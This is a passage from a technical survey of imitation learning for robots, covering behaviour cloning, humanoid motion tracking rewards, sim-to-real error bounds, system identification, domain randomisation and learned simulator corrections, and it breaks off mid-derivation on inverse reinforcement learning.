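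For finitely many actions, knowing the dynamics improves the worst-case dependence on the horizon from H² to H^(3/2). These results suggest that a simulator could help much more when actions are continuous, since a few trial runs would show when a cloned policy's deviations grow. They do not prove that a learner with a simulator will succeed, because it must still find a correction that works, and the demonstrations may not contain one.

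*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that two common practices can prevent this growth without a simulator. The first is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of commands and carries them out without observing the state in between. This prevents the clone from reacting wrongly to its own deviations. If a deviation halves at every step on its own, seven steps without a reaction reduce it to less than 1% of its original size. The guarantee requires long enough chunks and dynamics that are stable without feedback. A robot balancing on one leg does not meet the second condition, because it falls if it stops reacting.

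The second practice is to add noise while the expert is demonstrating, so that some recordings show how the expert corrects a deviation, which it may never do when performing at its best. Zhang and colleagues find that these recordings provide guidance in the directions where errors grow most easily. But the noise has to be planned before the data is collected. A learner with a fixed set of clean demonstrations cannot add the corrections later, because a simulator can push the robot off its path but cannot show how the expert would respond. For a stable system with suitable data, then, the case for training in a simulator is weaker than the exponential lower bounds suggest.

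### Failure with unlimited demonstrations

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) tested whether more data would solve the problem. They used scripted robot arms that imitate how people move, following narrow paths with smooth random variation and a plan that lasts for many steps. Their simulator produces up to 200,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, so a clone can train continuously without seeing the same demonstration twice.

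On two tasks, clones that chose a new command at every step failed almost completely even with this unlimited supply. Clones that chose 25 commands at a time, or half a second of motion, did well. This may be because errors compound, or because the demonstrator follows a plan, so its next command depends on more than the current state.

Park and Levine found evidence for both. They trained a clone that acted at every step but saw the state from a random zero to nine steps earlier. It had as many chances to make errors as the failed clones but performed well, though not as well as chunking. They also removed the demonstrator's memory by making it replan at every step. This reduced the difference between chunking and acting at every step but did not eliminate it.

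A demonstrator with memory is less of an obstacle in theory. Its occupancy measure satisfies the same flow constraints as any other, so some memoryless policy, possibly with a different rule at each step, has the same occupancy measure and expected reward. Cloning with unlimited data and no fitting error would recover this policy. The failures therefore suggest that memory causes problems when combined with small fitting errors. Matching in a simulator targets the occupancy measure directly, so it might work better, but Park and Levine tested only cloning.

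Their results also show that a clone's error on recorded data can be a poor predictor of its performance. Giving the clone the previous 24 states as well as the current one reduced its prediction error but could make its performance worse. When they changed only the relative scale of the inputs, the clones had nearly identical training and validation errors, but some completed the task far more often than others. The error on states that the clones themselves reached was a better predictor. Measuring that error requires an expert who can label those states, as the scripted demonstrator could. Without such an expert, an engineer can still run the clones in a simulator and count how often each one finishes the task, if a program can recognise success.

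## What has imitation in simulation achieved on robots?

The clearest successes are humanoid robots that dance, sprint and turn cartwheels after training in simulation on recordings of people. MIMIC-MD and replay estimation can't use such recordings, because motion capture records the positions of a performer's limbs but not the motor commands a robot would need to move the same way. Most of these robots therefore learned from a hand-written reward for staying close to the recording.

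### Before 2025

By 2010, Abbeel, Coates and Ng had flown a radio-controlled helicopter through flips, rolls and other aerobatics. They estimated a pilot's intended manoeuvre from several imperfect demonstrations and fitted a model of the helicopter to flight data. They then used the model to compute a controller that followed the estimated path.

In 2016, Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on simulated bodies, several of which learned to walk or run roughly as well as the expert from fewer than 30 trajectories. Two years later, Zhu and colleagues combined GAIL with reinforcement learning to train a simulated arm from camera images and about 30 human demonstrations per task, then tried block lifting and stacking on a physical arm. Rajaraman and colleagues cited this work as their robotics example in 2020, but its reward was a weighted sum of GAIL's reward and one written by hand for the task, so it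 was partly specified.

*Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) points out that GAIL also requires the expert's actions. DeepMimic, a 2018 method for animating simulated characters, works without them by comparing the character's pose with the recorded pose at the same moment and giving a reward that shrinks as the difference grows. *MimicKit* (Peng, 2025) describes DeepMimic as reliable for a wide range of motions but inflexible, because the policy stays close to one recording even when a new task requires something else.

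*AMP* (adversarial motion priors, 2021) returned to a discriminator because a hand-designed measure of pose error is hard to tune for every skill. The discriminator's input is short transitions between poses, so it needs neither actions nor a recording synchronized with the character. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) uses a weighted sum of this learned "style" reward and a task reward that the user still specifies. According to Peng, AMP adapts to new tasks more easily than DeepMimic but more often converges to a poor solution when the motion is fast and difficult.

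### What a tracking reward contains

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, use a reward that is typical of recent work and unusually short:

r = exp(−E₁/σ₁²) + exp(−E₂/σ₂²) + exp(−E₃/σ₃²) + exp(−E₄/σ₄²) − penalties

The four E's are mean squared errors in position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity over a chosen set of body parts. Each σ is a tolerance that the researchers set by experiment. If the tolerance for position is 10 centimetres, a typical error of 5 centimetres gives a score of 0.78 out of 1, and an error of 20 centimetres gives 0.02. The penalties discourage joint positions near their limits, abrupt changes in commands and collisions between the robot's own limbs.

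Before comparing the limbs, the program moves the recording to the robot's current place on the floor and turns it to face the same way as the robot. A robot that has drifted half a metre during a dance therefore isn't penalized for the position of its arms and legs. This suits a solo dance, but a robot dancing with a partner would need to keep to its planned position, which an optional term rewards.

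The simulator provides the physics and also lets the learner start anywhere in the recording, with the robot in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded speed. This spares the learner a long search, which is also why FILTER resets to the expert's states. BeyondMimic also starts more episodes just before the moments where the robot tends to fail. On three recordings of several minutes each, training with these extra starts succeeded within 8,000 to 10,000 iterations, while without them the robot still failed at a cartwheel, a spinning jump or a balance after 30,000.

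Liao and colleagues trained policies on 25 randomly chosen recordings from LAFAN1, a public motion-capture collection, most of them about three minutes long. The policies completed all 25 in a second simulator. For a physical Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, the researchers picked 29 difficult clips that fitted their test area. The robot turned two cartwheels in a row, sprinted, and jumped with a 360° spin. It also repeated some shorter motions five times in succession. The evidence from the real robot is mostly descriptive and doesn't include measurements of tracking error. The researchers mention occasional failures when the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong, for example while it was getting up from the floor.

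### One policy for 611 hours of motion

BeyondMimic trains a separate policy for each recording. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains a single policy that takes the next stretch of any recording as input and tracks it. The team adapted about 700 hours of motion capture to the G1's proportions and removed motions the robot could not perform, such as climbing stairs, which left 611 hours in 317,189 clips. Training in the Isaac Lab simulator took seven days on 128 graphics processors. The tracking reward was again hand-written, with the same formula for every clip.

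In simulation, the policy completed 99.6% of 7,016 clips showing kinds of movement that were absent from the training data. A clip counted as a failure if the height of the pelvis, a hand or a foot was ever off by more than 25 centimetres. The smallest network tested, with 1.2 million parameters instead of 42 million, completed 98.0%.

The test on the physical G1 is the most informative in this group because it has numerical results. The robot attempted 124 motions once each and completed 123. The average position error was 25.7 millimetres, compared with 22.3 for the same motions in simulation. Most of the difference came from the feet, whose error rose from 29.0 to 53.7 millimetres, while the upper body was almost as accurate as in simulation. These errors are measured relative to the pelvis, so they exclude any drift across the floor.

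Luo and colleagues' tracker, trained with a general reward for copying people, also ran better in simulation than OpenHomie, a controller trained specifically for walking with its own locomotion reward. At commanded speeds of up to 5 metres per second, the tracker stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86. OpenHomie's results fell sharply above about 2 metres per second, so the size of the difference depends on the range of speeds tested.

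### Learning the weights instead of tuning them

A tracking reward has many numbers to tune, and settings that suit one body or motion may not suit another. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, replace the weighted sum with a discriminator. Their method, ADD, works as follows:

1. At each moment, list the differences between the simulated character and the recording in every chosen feature, such as joint positions and speeds. Call this list Δ.
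2. Train a discriminator D to give a high score to perfect tracking and a low score to the policy's own lists. The only example of perfect tracking is a list of zeros.
3. Reward the policy with −log(1 − D(Δ)).

A discriminator score of 0.1 earns a reward of 0.11, and a score of 0.5 earns 0.69. As the policy masters some features, the discriminator relies more on those that still differ, so the emphasis shifts to them without manual reweighting. As in GAIL, an unrestricted discriminator would give the policy no useful direction, so training also penalises overly steep changes in D.

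GAIL and AMP compare distributions, while ADD compares the character with the recording frame by frame. The table gives average position errors in metres for a simulated humanoid:

| Motion | DeepMimic's hand-tuned reward | ADD's learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.013 | 0.165 |
| Sideflip | 0.138 | 0.145 |
| Cartwheel | 0.144 | 0.017 |
| Vault over boxes | 0.223 | 0.030 |
| 91 minutes of mixed motions | 0.029 | 0.028 |

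On the 13 single motions tested, ADD had the lower error on seven and DeepMimic on five, and they tied on one. DeepMimic's policies never got over the boxes and ran in place after tripping, and about half of its training runs on the cartwheel ended in a poor solution. ADD's policy never learned the sideflip; it stayed standing. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues disabled a common safeguard that ends an episode when the pose is far from the recording, because AMP, the third method compared, cannot use it. ADD and DeepMimic might both do better with it.

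The result for running shows that the designer's choice of features still influences the weights, even though the designer no longer sets them directly. The position of the pelvis matters most for running but accounts for only three numbers in a long list, and the researchers suspect that the penalty on steepness keeps D from giving those three enough weight.

Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, used ADD's reward to train a policy for a physical G1. Their differentiable simulator returns the next state and how that state would change if the action were slightly different. The learner can use these derivatives to calculate how to adjust its policy, instead of finding out by trial and error. But the derivatives fluctuate wildly when a foot hits the ground, so the researchers simulate ten slightly shifted copies of the robot whenever the contact force exceeds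 400 newtons, and average the results.

The training data consisted of four 15-second recordings of a run, a jump, a fight and a dance. Training took less than a tenth as many simulated steps as PPO, the usual trial-and-error algorithm for such tasks. The G1 robot then performed the motions without further training, but the evidence is video, with no count of attempts or measurement of errors.

### Turning a tracker into an expert

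A tracking policy that works in simulation can supply the motor commands that motion capture lacks. Liao and colleagues trained trackers on walking motions, ran them in simulation, and trained one policy to imitate the resulting states and actions. This policy is a diffusion model that refines random noise into a short plan of future states and actions. A user can steer it after training by adding a penalty, such as the squared difference between the planned velocity and the velocity set on a joystick.

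In tests of 50 runs each, the policy followed a sequence of joystick commands 80% of the time when it predicted the positions of body parts, and never when it predicted joint angles. Small errors in joint angles add up from the hip to the foot.

The learner can also query the tracker as an expert, which it can't do with a motion-capture performer. In *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the tracker this way for DAgger. Their learner receives only a few targets, such as where one hand should be a moment later, and must generate the rest of the movement. When it drifts into an unfamiliar state in simulation, the tracker takes over for a short recovery, which is added to the training data.

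The researchers report that small errors still compounded when the policy ran by itself. They added a second stage of training on a tracking reward, using derivatives from a learned model of the simulator. This stage raised tracking success by more than 50% over imitation alone. DAgger's guarantee depends on whether the learner can represent the expert's policy, and this learner sees much less of the recording than the tracker does. That may partly explain why the second stage helped so much.

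Trackers can improve adversarial imitation too. When researchers adapt human motion to a robot's proportions, the feet may slide along the floor or sink into it. If a discriminator learns to detect these faults, it rejects everything the policy does for lacking them, however good the style. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a tracker and a task policy at the same time, and its discriminator compares only these two. Both obey the simulator's physics, so neither has the faults of the adapted recordings.

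The task policy receives its task reward plus a multiple of log(ρᴱ(s)/ρᴰ(s)), where ρᴱ(s) is how often the tracker visits state s and ρᴰ(s) is how often the task policy does. Before weighting, this log term adds 1.1 in a state that the tracker visits three times as often as the task policy, and subtracts 1.1 in a state that it visits a third as often. The term's average over the task policy's states is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. If the term's weight is too large, the two policies can become alike while neither does what it was trained to do. On a physical robot, the task policy kept the intended style while walking, recovered from disturbances, climbed obstacles of several heights and performed a flip on command.

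### Driving from logs

Driving seems closer to the setting in the theory, because one can largely infer how the driver steered and braked from the car's logged path. A simulator can also reproduce the motion of the learner's own car quite well. Other road users are harder to simulate. If the simulator replays their logged movements, a car behind the learner will drive into it when the learner brakes earlier than the human did.

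Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues (2021), in *Urban Driver*, built a differentiable simulator from maps and logged traffic, trained a policy in it on 100 hours of human driving, and ran it on real cars in a city. In the simulator, the policy trained on the consequences of its own mistakes without new labels from drivers. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of logs. In simulated tests, imitation did well in easy situations, but adding a simple hand-written safety reward reduced failures by over 38% in the hardest ones. Logs of good drivers contain few dangerous situations, so they provide little evidence about what to do in them, but a program can easily detect a collision.

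### How far the theory applies

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish "explicit" imitation, in which the data include the expert's actions, from "implicit" imitation, in which they contain only states. Nearly all the humanoid systems start from states alone, so they cannot copy recorded actions or get the better guarantee that MIMIC-MD gets from doing so. They can still match how often the expert visits each state at each step, which is enough if the hidden reward depends only on the state. *NIL* (2026) does not need a recorded expert at all. A video generator produces a clip of the movement, and the reward measures how closely a video of the simulated robot resembles it. For humanoid walking, the results matched those of methods trained on motion capture.

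Tracking is a special case of matching in which there is only one demonstration, so the estimated occupancy measure puts all its probability on one pose at each step. As with motor commands, total variation distance is too strict, because it is 1 whether the robot is a millimetre off or lying on the floor. A tracking reward replaces it with a gradual distance, and somebody has to decide which differences count and by how much. When a waiter carries a tray, the tilt of the hand holding it matters far more than the angle of the head, but the recording does not contain that information.

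Small tracking errors limit the imitation gap if each centimetre of error changes the true reward of a step by at most L. An average error of e centimetres then lowers the total reward over an episode of H steps by at most L·e·H. This condition fails when the reward depends on a detail that the average error doesn't capture. In the experiments of Aditya and colleagues, the policy trained with PPO tracked the jump slightly more accurately than their own policy, with an average error of 18.0 centimetres compared with 18.6. But the PPO policy kept both feet on the ground, so it would have earned no reward for jumping.

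These systems still need reward design, but it takes much less work. SONIC uses one reward formula for more than 300,000 clips, without a separate description of dancing, boxing or crawling. People still had to define what counts as being close to a recording.

None of these results comes with a bound on the imitation gap. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), Schoellig, Müller and colleagues list no built-in guarantees of stability or safety for reinforcement learning without a model, the method BeyondMimic and SONIC use. The main evidence is hardware trials, which mostly measure whether the robot finished without falling and how far its limbs were from the reference. The theory's measure of success is instead the expert's own reward.

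### Compared with policies cloned from teleoperation

The main alternative uses no simulator. People operate a robot remotely, and a large neural network, called a vision-language-action model, learns to predict their commands from camera images and a written instruction. The robot can execute these commands directly, so cloning is possible, and nobody has to model how a carrot or a bin lid behaves. The main weakness of these models, described in the survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, is that most of them react to what they currently see without predicting the effects of their actions. They may choose an action that looks reasonable but makes a later step impossible.

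Luo and colleagues combined the two approaches. Operators wearing virtual-reality equipment controlled the G1 through the SONIC tracker, and a vision-language-action model learned from the recordings. For all tasks but the first, the model outputs a compressed code for a whole-body movement, which the tracker turns into motor commands, along with the positions of the finger joints. The results on the physical robot were:

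| Task | Demonstrations | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an apple on a plate | 300 | 20 | 90% |
| Pick up a carrot | 3,900 (13 objects) | 20 | 75% |
| Pick up a scrub | same 3,900 | 20 | 95% |
| Open a bin with a foot pedal | 200 | 10 | 70% |
| Throw a can into the pedal bin | 1,000 | 10 | 60% |
| Put a drill in a box and shelve it | 300 | 10 | 70% |

With so few trials, six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 85%. A comparison within the experiment is more convincing. When the model had to output explicit body poses instead of the tracker's code, success fell from 70% to 20% on the pedal task and from 60% to zero on the can task. The cloned model therefore depends heavily on a suitable interface to the part trained in simulation.

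This division of labour suggests that training in simulation currently leads in balance, running and acrobatics. A person can't operate a humanoid's ankles quickly enough to keep it upright, so a controller must be able to balance the robot before anyone can record a demonstration. A fall in simulation also does no harm, whereas Gao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt on a real robot may damage something or leave the robot unable to continue.

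Cloning works better than imitation in simulation for handling varied objects by sight. An operator can demonstrate a new task in an afternoon, while a simulator would need a model of every object, and simulators are least accurate at modeling contact. The evidence for this half of the comparison is less direct, because studies of humanoid tracking and studies of cloned arms rarely test the same task. The pedal bin is one of the few tasks that needs both vision and balance, since the robot has to find the pedal by sight and then stand on one leg to press it. Learning the task took only 200 demonstrations, probably because the tracker had already learned to balance from 611 hours of other people's movements.

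## What happens when the simulator is wrong or the robot cannot copy the expert?

The guarantees for known dynamics assume that the simulator is exactly right, and most also assume that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. Robots rarely satisfy either assumption. A simulator may use the wrong friction for a knee joint, and a robot may have fewer joints or poorer sensors than the person it imitates. The performance a policy loses when it moves from a simulator to a physical robot is called the sim-to-real gap.

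### How small errors add up

Suppose every simulated transition is within a total variation distance ε of the true one, and run the same policy in both worlds. We can pair the two runs so that each step separates them with probability at most ε. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the chance that they have separated is at most εt. Separated runs differ by at most 1 point of reward per step, and adding up the H steps gives

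|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ ε(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2.

This is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, the policy's value can be wrong by up to 4.95 points. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the exact probability instead of rounding it up to εt. This gives a bound of H − (1 − (1 − ε)^H)/ε, or 4.8 in this example. No smaller bound is possible, because the error is exactly this large when a robot in reality stays in a state worth 1 point per step, but in the simulator has probability ε per step of falling into a worthless state that it never leaves.

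Simulator error can affect an imitation learner twice, because the learner looks for the policy whose simulated behaviour best matches the demonstrations. A wrong simulator can make a bad policy look like a good match and the expert's own policy look like a bad one. Each error can add as much as 4.8 points, for a total of up to 9.6. By comparison, the statistical bound for MIMIC-MD with 20 states and 10,000 demonstrations was 2.0, ignoring constants. More demonstrations reduce the statistical bound but not the 9.6 points from the simulator. Reducing those to 2 points would require an ε of about 0.0002, or one wrong transition in 5,000.

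Rajaraman and colleagues allowed for small errors in the transition probabilities when they analysed MIMIC-MD, but they did not calculate how much a given error adds to the bound. By the argument above, the error adds a term of order εH², so an inaccurate model can bring back the quadratic growth that known dynamics were supposed to reduce. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that a sharper proof cannot remove this dependence on the horizon, and that improvements have to come from how people train the simulator.

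### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The calculation uses the simulator's largest error anywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits. Suppose a simulator is wrong by 0.1 in one of every hundred states the policy visits and exact in the rest. The bound is 90 points out of 100 using the largest error, but about 5 using the average error if the mistakes are spread evenly over the episode.

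The calculation also assumes that one wrong transition can lose all the reward remaining in the episode. Suppose instead that the policy can recover from a disturbance, so that its expected future reward differs by at most c points between any two possible next states. Each step then adds at most εc to the error, and the total is at most εcH. With c = 3, this bound is 0.3 points instead of 4.8. The constant c resembles recoverability, except that the learner's own policy has to recover without the expert taking over.

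Feedback provides this kind of recovery. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded a humanoid's commands in one simulator and replayed them in another without letting the robot react. The average position error was 19.5 millimetres for quarter-second replays and 80.8 millimetres for one-second replays. But policies trained in the second simulator completed every test motion in the first when they could observe the robot and react. The test was lenient, since a motion counted as a failure only if the body parts were more than half a metre off on average.

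Total variation distance is too strict for a physics engine that returns a single next state, just as it is for motor commands. If model error is measured as physical distance instead, its effect depends on stability, as does the effect of small errors in a cloned policy. If each step adds an error of 1 millimetre and the controlled robot halves its deviation at every step, the total deviation never exceeds 2 millimetres.

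### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification means choosing the simulator's parameters so that simulated motion matches recorded motion. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives the usual objective as the total prediction error plus a penalty for parameters that deviate from their design values.

Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, fitted four parameters per joint (inertia, damping, friction and an offset in the position reading) and one delay for the whole robot. That makes 49 parameters for a robot with 12 joints. They held the robot's body in the air so that contact forces would not affect the fit, and swung all its joints back and forth at rising frequencies. They then replayed the same commands on 4,096 simulated copies with different parameters, and used an evolutionary search to reduce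 the difference between the simulated and real joint positions. The search took 10 to 24 hours on one graphics processor.

ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kilograms, could not walk forward with a policy trained in a simulator that used only the design data, and a crane had to catch it. A policy trained with the same reward in a simulator fitted to about 20 seconds of data walked at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1. Neither training run varied the parameters of the robot's dynamics, so the difference comes from the fit. A neural network that models the motors did equally well, but it needed more data and torque sensors.

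The fitted parameters need not be physically correct, as with the arms that Yang and colleagues fitted. On another robot, the fitted inertia of one hip joint was about four times what the motor and its control software explain. The researchers attribute part of this to design files that underestimate the leg's weight distribution. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) therefore chooses test motions that make the effects of different parameters easier to separate. This improved predictions of new motions on a real humanoid, the Booster K1.

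### Training in many simulators at once

In domain randomisation, each training episode draws friction, masses or motor strengths at random, and the learner looks for one policy that does well on average instead of trying to find the true parameters. If the real robot resembles some of the simulated ones, the policy has a good chance of working on it.

The review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes several successes on real hardware. An object detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom learned to turn objects in its fingers. A later version manipulated a Rubik's Cube after training in which the randomisation ranges widened as the policy improved.

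Training over wide ranges of simulator settings makes the robot cautious. A robot that must use the same gait on ice and rubber can't push off as hard as one trained only for rubber. Wide ranges also lengthen training, and they usually cover only fixed quantities such as mass, so they may omit the effect that matters. Theory gives another reason to keep the ranges narrow. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a bound on the sim-to-real gap that grows as M³ log M with the number M of candidate simulators, so doubling M raises the bound more than eightfold. The paper studies a version of domain randomization that first uses real data to concentrate on plausible simulators.

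For choosing the ranges, SimOpt suits an unspecified reward better than BayRn. It adjusts the ranges until simulated runs resemble real ones, so it needs no reward from the real robot. BayRn uses the rewards the real robot earns, so someone has to define success first. Randomisation also complicates moment matching, because the demonstrations come from one environment while the learner's averages are taken over many. If half the simulated corridors have a slip rate of 10% and half have 30%, a robot that does exactly what the expert did still lands in the drain twice as often as in the recordings.

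### Adding a learned correction

Some errors do not correspond to any parameter in the simulator. A residual model keeps the simulator and trains a network g to predict what it leaves out:

f_real(s, a) ≈ f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a).

*ASAP* applies the correction to the action instead of the next state. The team trained policies in simulation to track human motions, ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid, and recorded the results with motion capture. They then set the simulator to each recorded state, applied the recorded action plus a correction, and used reward to train the correction to reproduce the next recorded state. They trained the policies further in this corrected simulator, then ran them on the robot without the correction. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, the correction weakens the simulated commands, so the policies learn to push harder.

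With the correction, the average position error for a kick on the real G1 fell from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres. For a one-legged balancing pose that was not in the correction's training data, it fell from 159 to 112 millimetres. These are moderate gains on two motions. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recorded clips, but the motors overheated and two robots broke during data collection, so the team corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips.

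Dao and Fern (2026) avoid motion capture in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* by applying the idea of moment matching to the simulator. They run the same policy in simulation and on the real robot, and compare how often each joint position, joint speed and command occurs, ignoring the order. A search then adjusts small networks that add a torque at each joint until the frequencies match. The real and simulated runs don't have to start in the same state or stay synchronised, which is hard to arrange for a walking robot.

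Dao and Fern tied a spring to one leg of a Go2, a four-legged robot, and collected just over four minutes of data. The original policy drifted by more than two metres in four-second trials and failed when told to walk sideways in one direction. After further training in the corrected simulator, the drift was about half a metre or less. They also had an unmodified Go2 walk on its hind legs. Its forward drift fell from 1.2 to 0.2 metres in one sideways test, but its drift rose from zero to 0.25 metres in one turning test. They measured these distances by hand to within about 5 centimetres.

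Their tests between simulators suggest that the right correction depends on the type of error. When the simulators differed only in joint friction and inertia, fitting six parameters closed the gap, and the more flexible networks gave no benefit. When they differed by a spring, fitting friction and inertia made the policy much worse, while the networks helped.

Any correction also depends on where the data come from. A policy for Digit, a humanoid, fell over whenever it tried to walk backwards, so the recordings contained no backward walking. The fitted simulator did not reproduce the falls, and policies trained in it failed in the same way. Adding recordings of falls doesn't solve the problem, because the search can match them by changing the simulator so that the robot falls for an unrelated reason.

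### Improving the policy on the robot itself

Fine-tuning on hardware continues the training on the physical robot, where the dynamics are correct by definition. But reinforcement learning needs a reward for each trial, and the robot may not be able to measure it. Dao and Fern could not calculate their walking reward on the Go2 because it depends on contacts and body speed, which the robot's sensors do not provide. An imitation reward that uses only joint positions would avoid this problem. Trial and error on hardware also wears out the robot, as the broken G1s show.

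A less demanding form of adaptation leaves the policy's weights unchanged. A second network estimates the current dynamics, such as how slippery the floor is, from the last few observations, and the policy takes this estimate as an extra input. Dao and Fern point out that such a policy can still handle only the range of dynamics covered in training.

### Simulators learned from data

A neural network can also replace the physics engine entirely. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* warns that a plausible predicted video may show a future the robot cannot bring about, and that accurate short-term predictions do not guarantee good behaviour over a long task.

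Experiments with learned corrections show how this can happen. Gao, Xiao and colleagues compared their method with a network that corrects the predicted next state directly, again using a second simulator in place of reality. In quarter-second replays, the network raised the position error from 19.5 to 24.4 millimetres, but in one-second replays it lowered the error from 80.8 to 68.1 millimetres. Yet policies trained with this correction completed only two thirds of the hardest motions, while policies trained in the uncorrected simulator completed them all.

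Dao and Fern found a similar problem when they fitted correction networks one step at a time. During fitting, the simulator returned to a true state after every step, but during policy training it continued from its own predictions and reached states unlike those the networks had learned from. The resulting policies were worse than the original. Fitting over 20 steps at a time worked better.

A learner may also exploit the model's errors, because it selects the policy that performs best in the model, even if that policy performs badly outside it. One defence is to train several networks and penalise the policy for going where their predictions disagree. *Beyond Conservatism* points out that a policy trained this way avoids uncertain states, so it never collects the data that would make them less uncertain. Its algorithm, RECON, therefore trains a second policy to explore uncertain states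 from which the main policy is likely to return to expert-like behaviour. In a 500-step episode, the second policy controls 150 steps and the main policy controls the rest. RECON imitated the expert better with the same amount of interaction, but all eight test environments were simulated.

### When the robot cannot do what the expert does

Even with a perfect simulator, a robot cannot make a movement that its body does not allow. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) separates three causes of an imitation gap: an imperfect search for the best policy, too few demonstrations, and a policy class that does not contain the expert's policy. More data and computing power reduce the first two but not the third. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures a human driver responds to, and a robot arm without a sense of touch may not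 be able to insert a peg as a person does. Even two robots of the same model can behave differently because of manufacturing differences and wear.

If some mistakes are unavoidable, the learner should choose the least harmful ones. Suppose a robot's camera cannot distinguish two floor markings. The expert turns left at one and right at the other, so the robot has to be wrong at one of them. A mistake at the first causes a one-step detour, while a mistake at the second leaves the robot in a dead end for the remaining 90 steps. Both markings are equally common in the demonstrations, so cloning does not favor either mistake. In a simulator, the robot can find that the first mistake takes it away from the expert's usual states for one step and the second for 90.

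Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that known dynamics are enough to make a good choice. Their algorithm STILE computes the occupancy measure of every candidate policy and runs a tournament to find the one that agrees best with the demonstrations. With H in place of their discounted horizon, and ignoring logarithmic factors, its gap is at most

3H · min over π of ‖d^π − dᴱ‖₁, plus a term of order H√(log(|Π|/δ)/N).

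Here d is the occupancy measure averaged over the episode, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The second term disappears with more demonstrations, but the first does not. If the best available policy differs from the expert by 0.02 in total, the first term is 6 points in a 100-step task. For a given mismatch, this term grows only linearly with the horizon, unlike cloning's loss when the policy class lacks the expert's policy. STILE has to compare all the candidates, so it is impractical as an algorithm, and the result is about how much data is needed.

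Practical algorithms save computation by resetting the simulator to states from the demonstrations. This may be less useful if the robot cannot reach those states. For example, a humanoid might learn to land a backflip from the halfway point without being able to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states from other sources, such as clumsier demonstrations by the robot. They prove that this helps if the added states cover those that the best achievable policy visits, and their experiments on simulated control and walking tasks support this.

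### Stopping when the dynamics have changed

A robot may also meet conditions its training did not cover. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) allows the learner to halt in that case. The learner receives ordinary demonstrations from a training environment and recordings of the same expert in a changed environment that show the states but not the actions. Dashcam footage from a new city, for example, shows where drivers went but not how they steered.

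Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, keeps only the candidate policies that reproduce every demonstrated action. It picks one of them to control the robot and a few others as validators, and halts the robot as soon as a validator would act differently. Suppose the demonstrations in the corridor contain no slips, and the robot then moves to a building with a more slippery floor. If it landed in the drain, some of the remaining candidates would stride out and others would stay there. If the controlling policy and its validators include both kinds, the robot crosses the wet patch as usual but halts if it lands in the drain.

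The algorithm uses the recordings from the changed environment to choose validators that disagree at the relevant points. A set needs at most 20 validators to halt in time on all but 5% of those recordings, on average for any given competing policy, regardless of episode length. The algorithm combines several such sets to be more certain.

When the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class Π, Goel and colleagues bound both the chance of halting in the training environment and the extra cost before halting in the changed one, as a share of the maximum cost. With n recordings of each kind, both bounds shrink as √(log|Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors. The constants are large, so with a million candidate policies, a million recordings of each kind and 95% confidence, the bounds guarantee only that both quantities are below about 14%.

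The analysis does not penalize halting, and the robot may halt often if the new environment is very different. A car can usually pull over, but a humanoid halfway through a cartwheel needs another controller to bring it safely to rest.

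## What does a successful imitation reveal about the hidden reward?

A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure earns the expert's expected reward, whatever that reward is, so its success is weak evidence about which reward the expert had in mind. GAIL is an extreme case because its learned reward becomes constant when the imitation is perfect. Once its policy visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does, the best discriminator's output c is one half everywhere, and the reward −log c is about 0.69 for every pair.

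Matching the expert's performance is enough for a robot that will do the same task under the same conditions. To make the robot work on a different floor or do better than the expert, designers need to know something about what the expert wants.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a policy optimal when the learner knows both the policy and the dynamics exactly. In the basic version, the reward R depends only on the state, and a factor γ discounts each further step. Call the expert's action in every state action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ the matrix for some other action a. The expert's value in each state is the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows:

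V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

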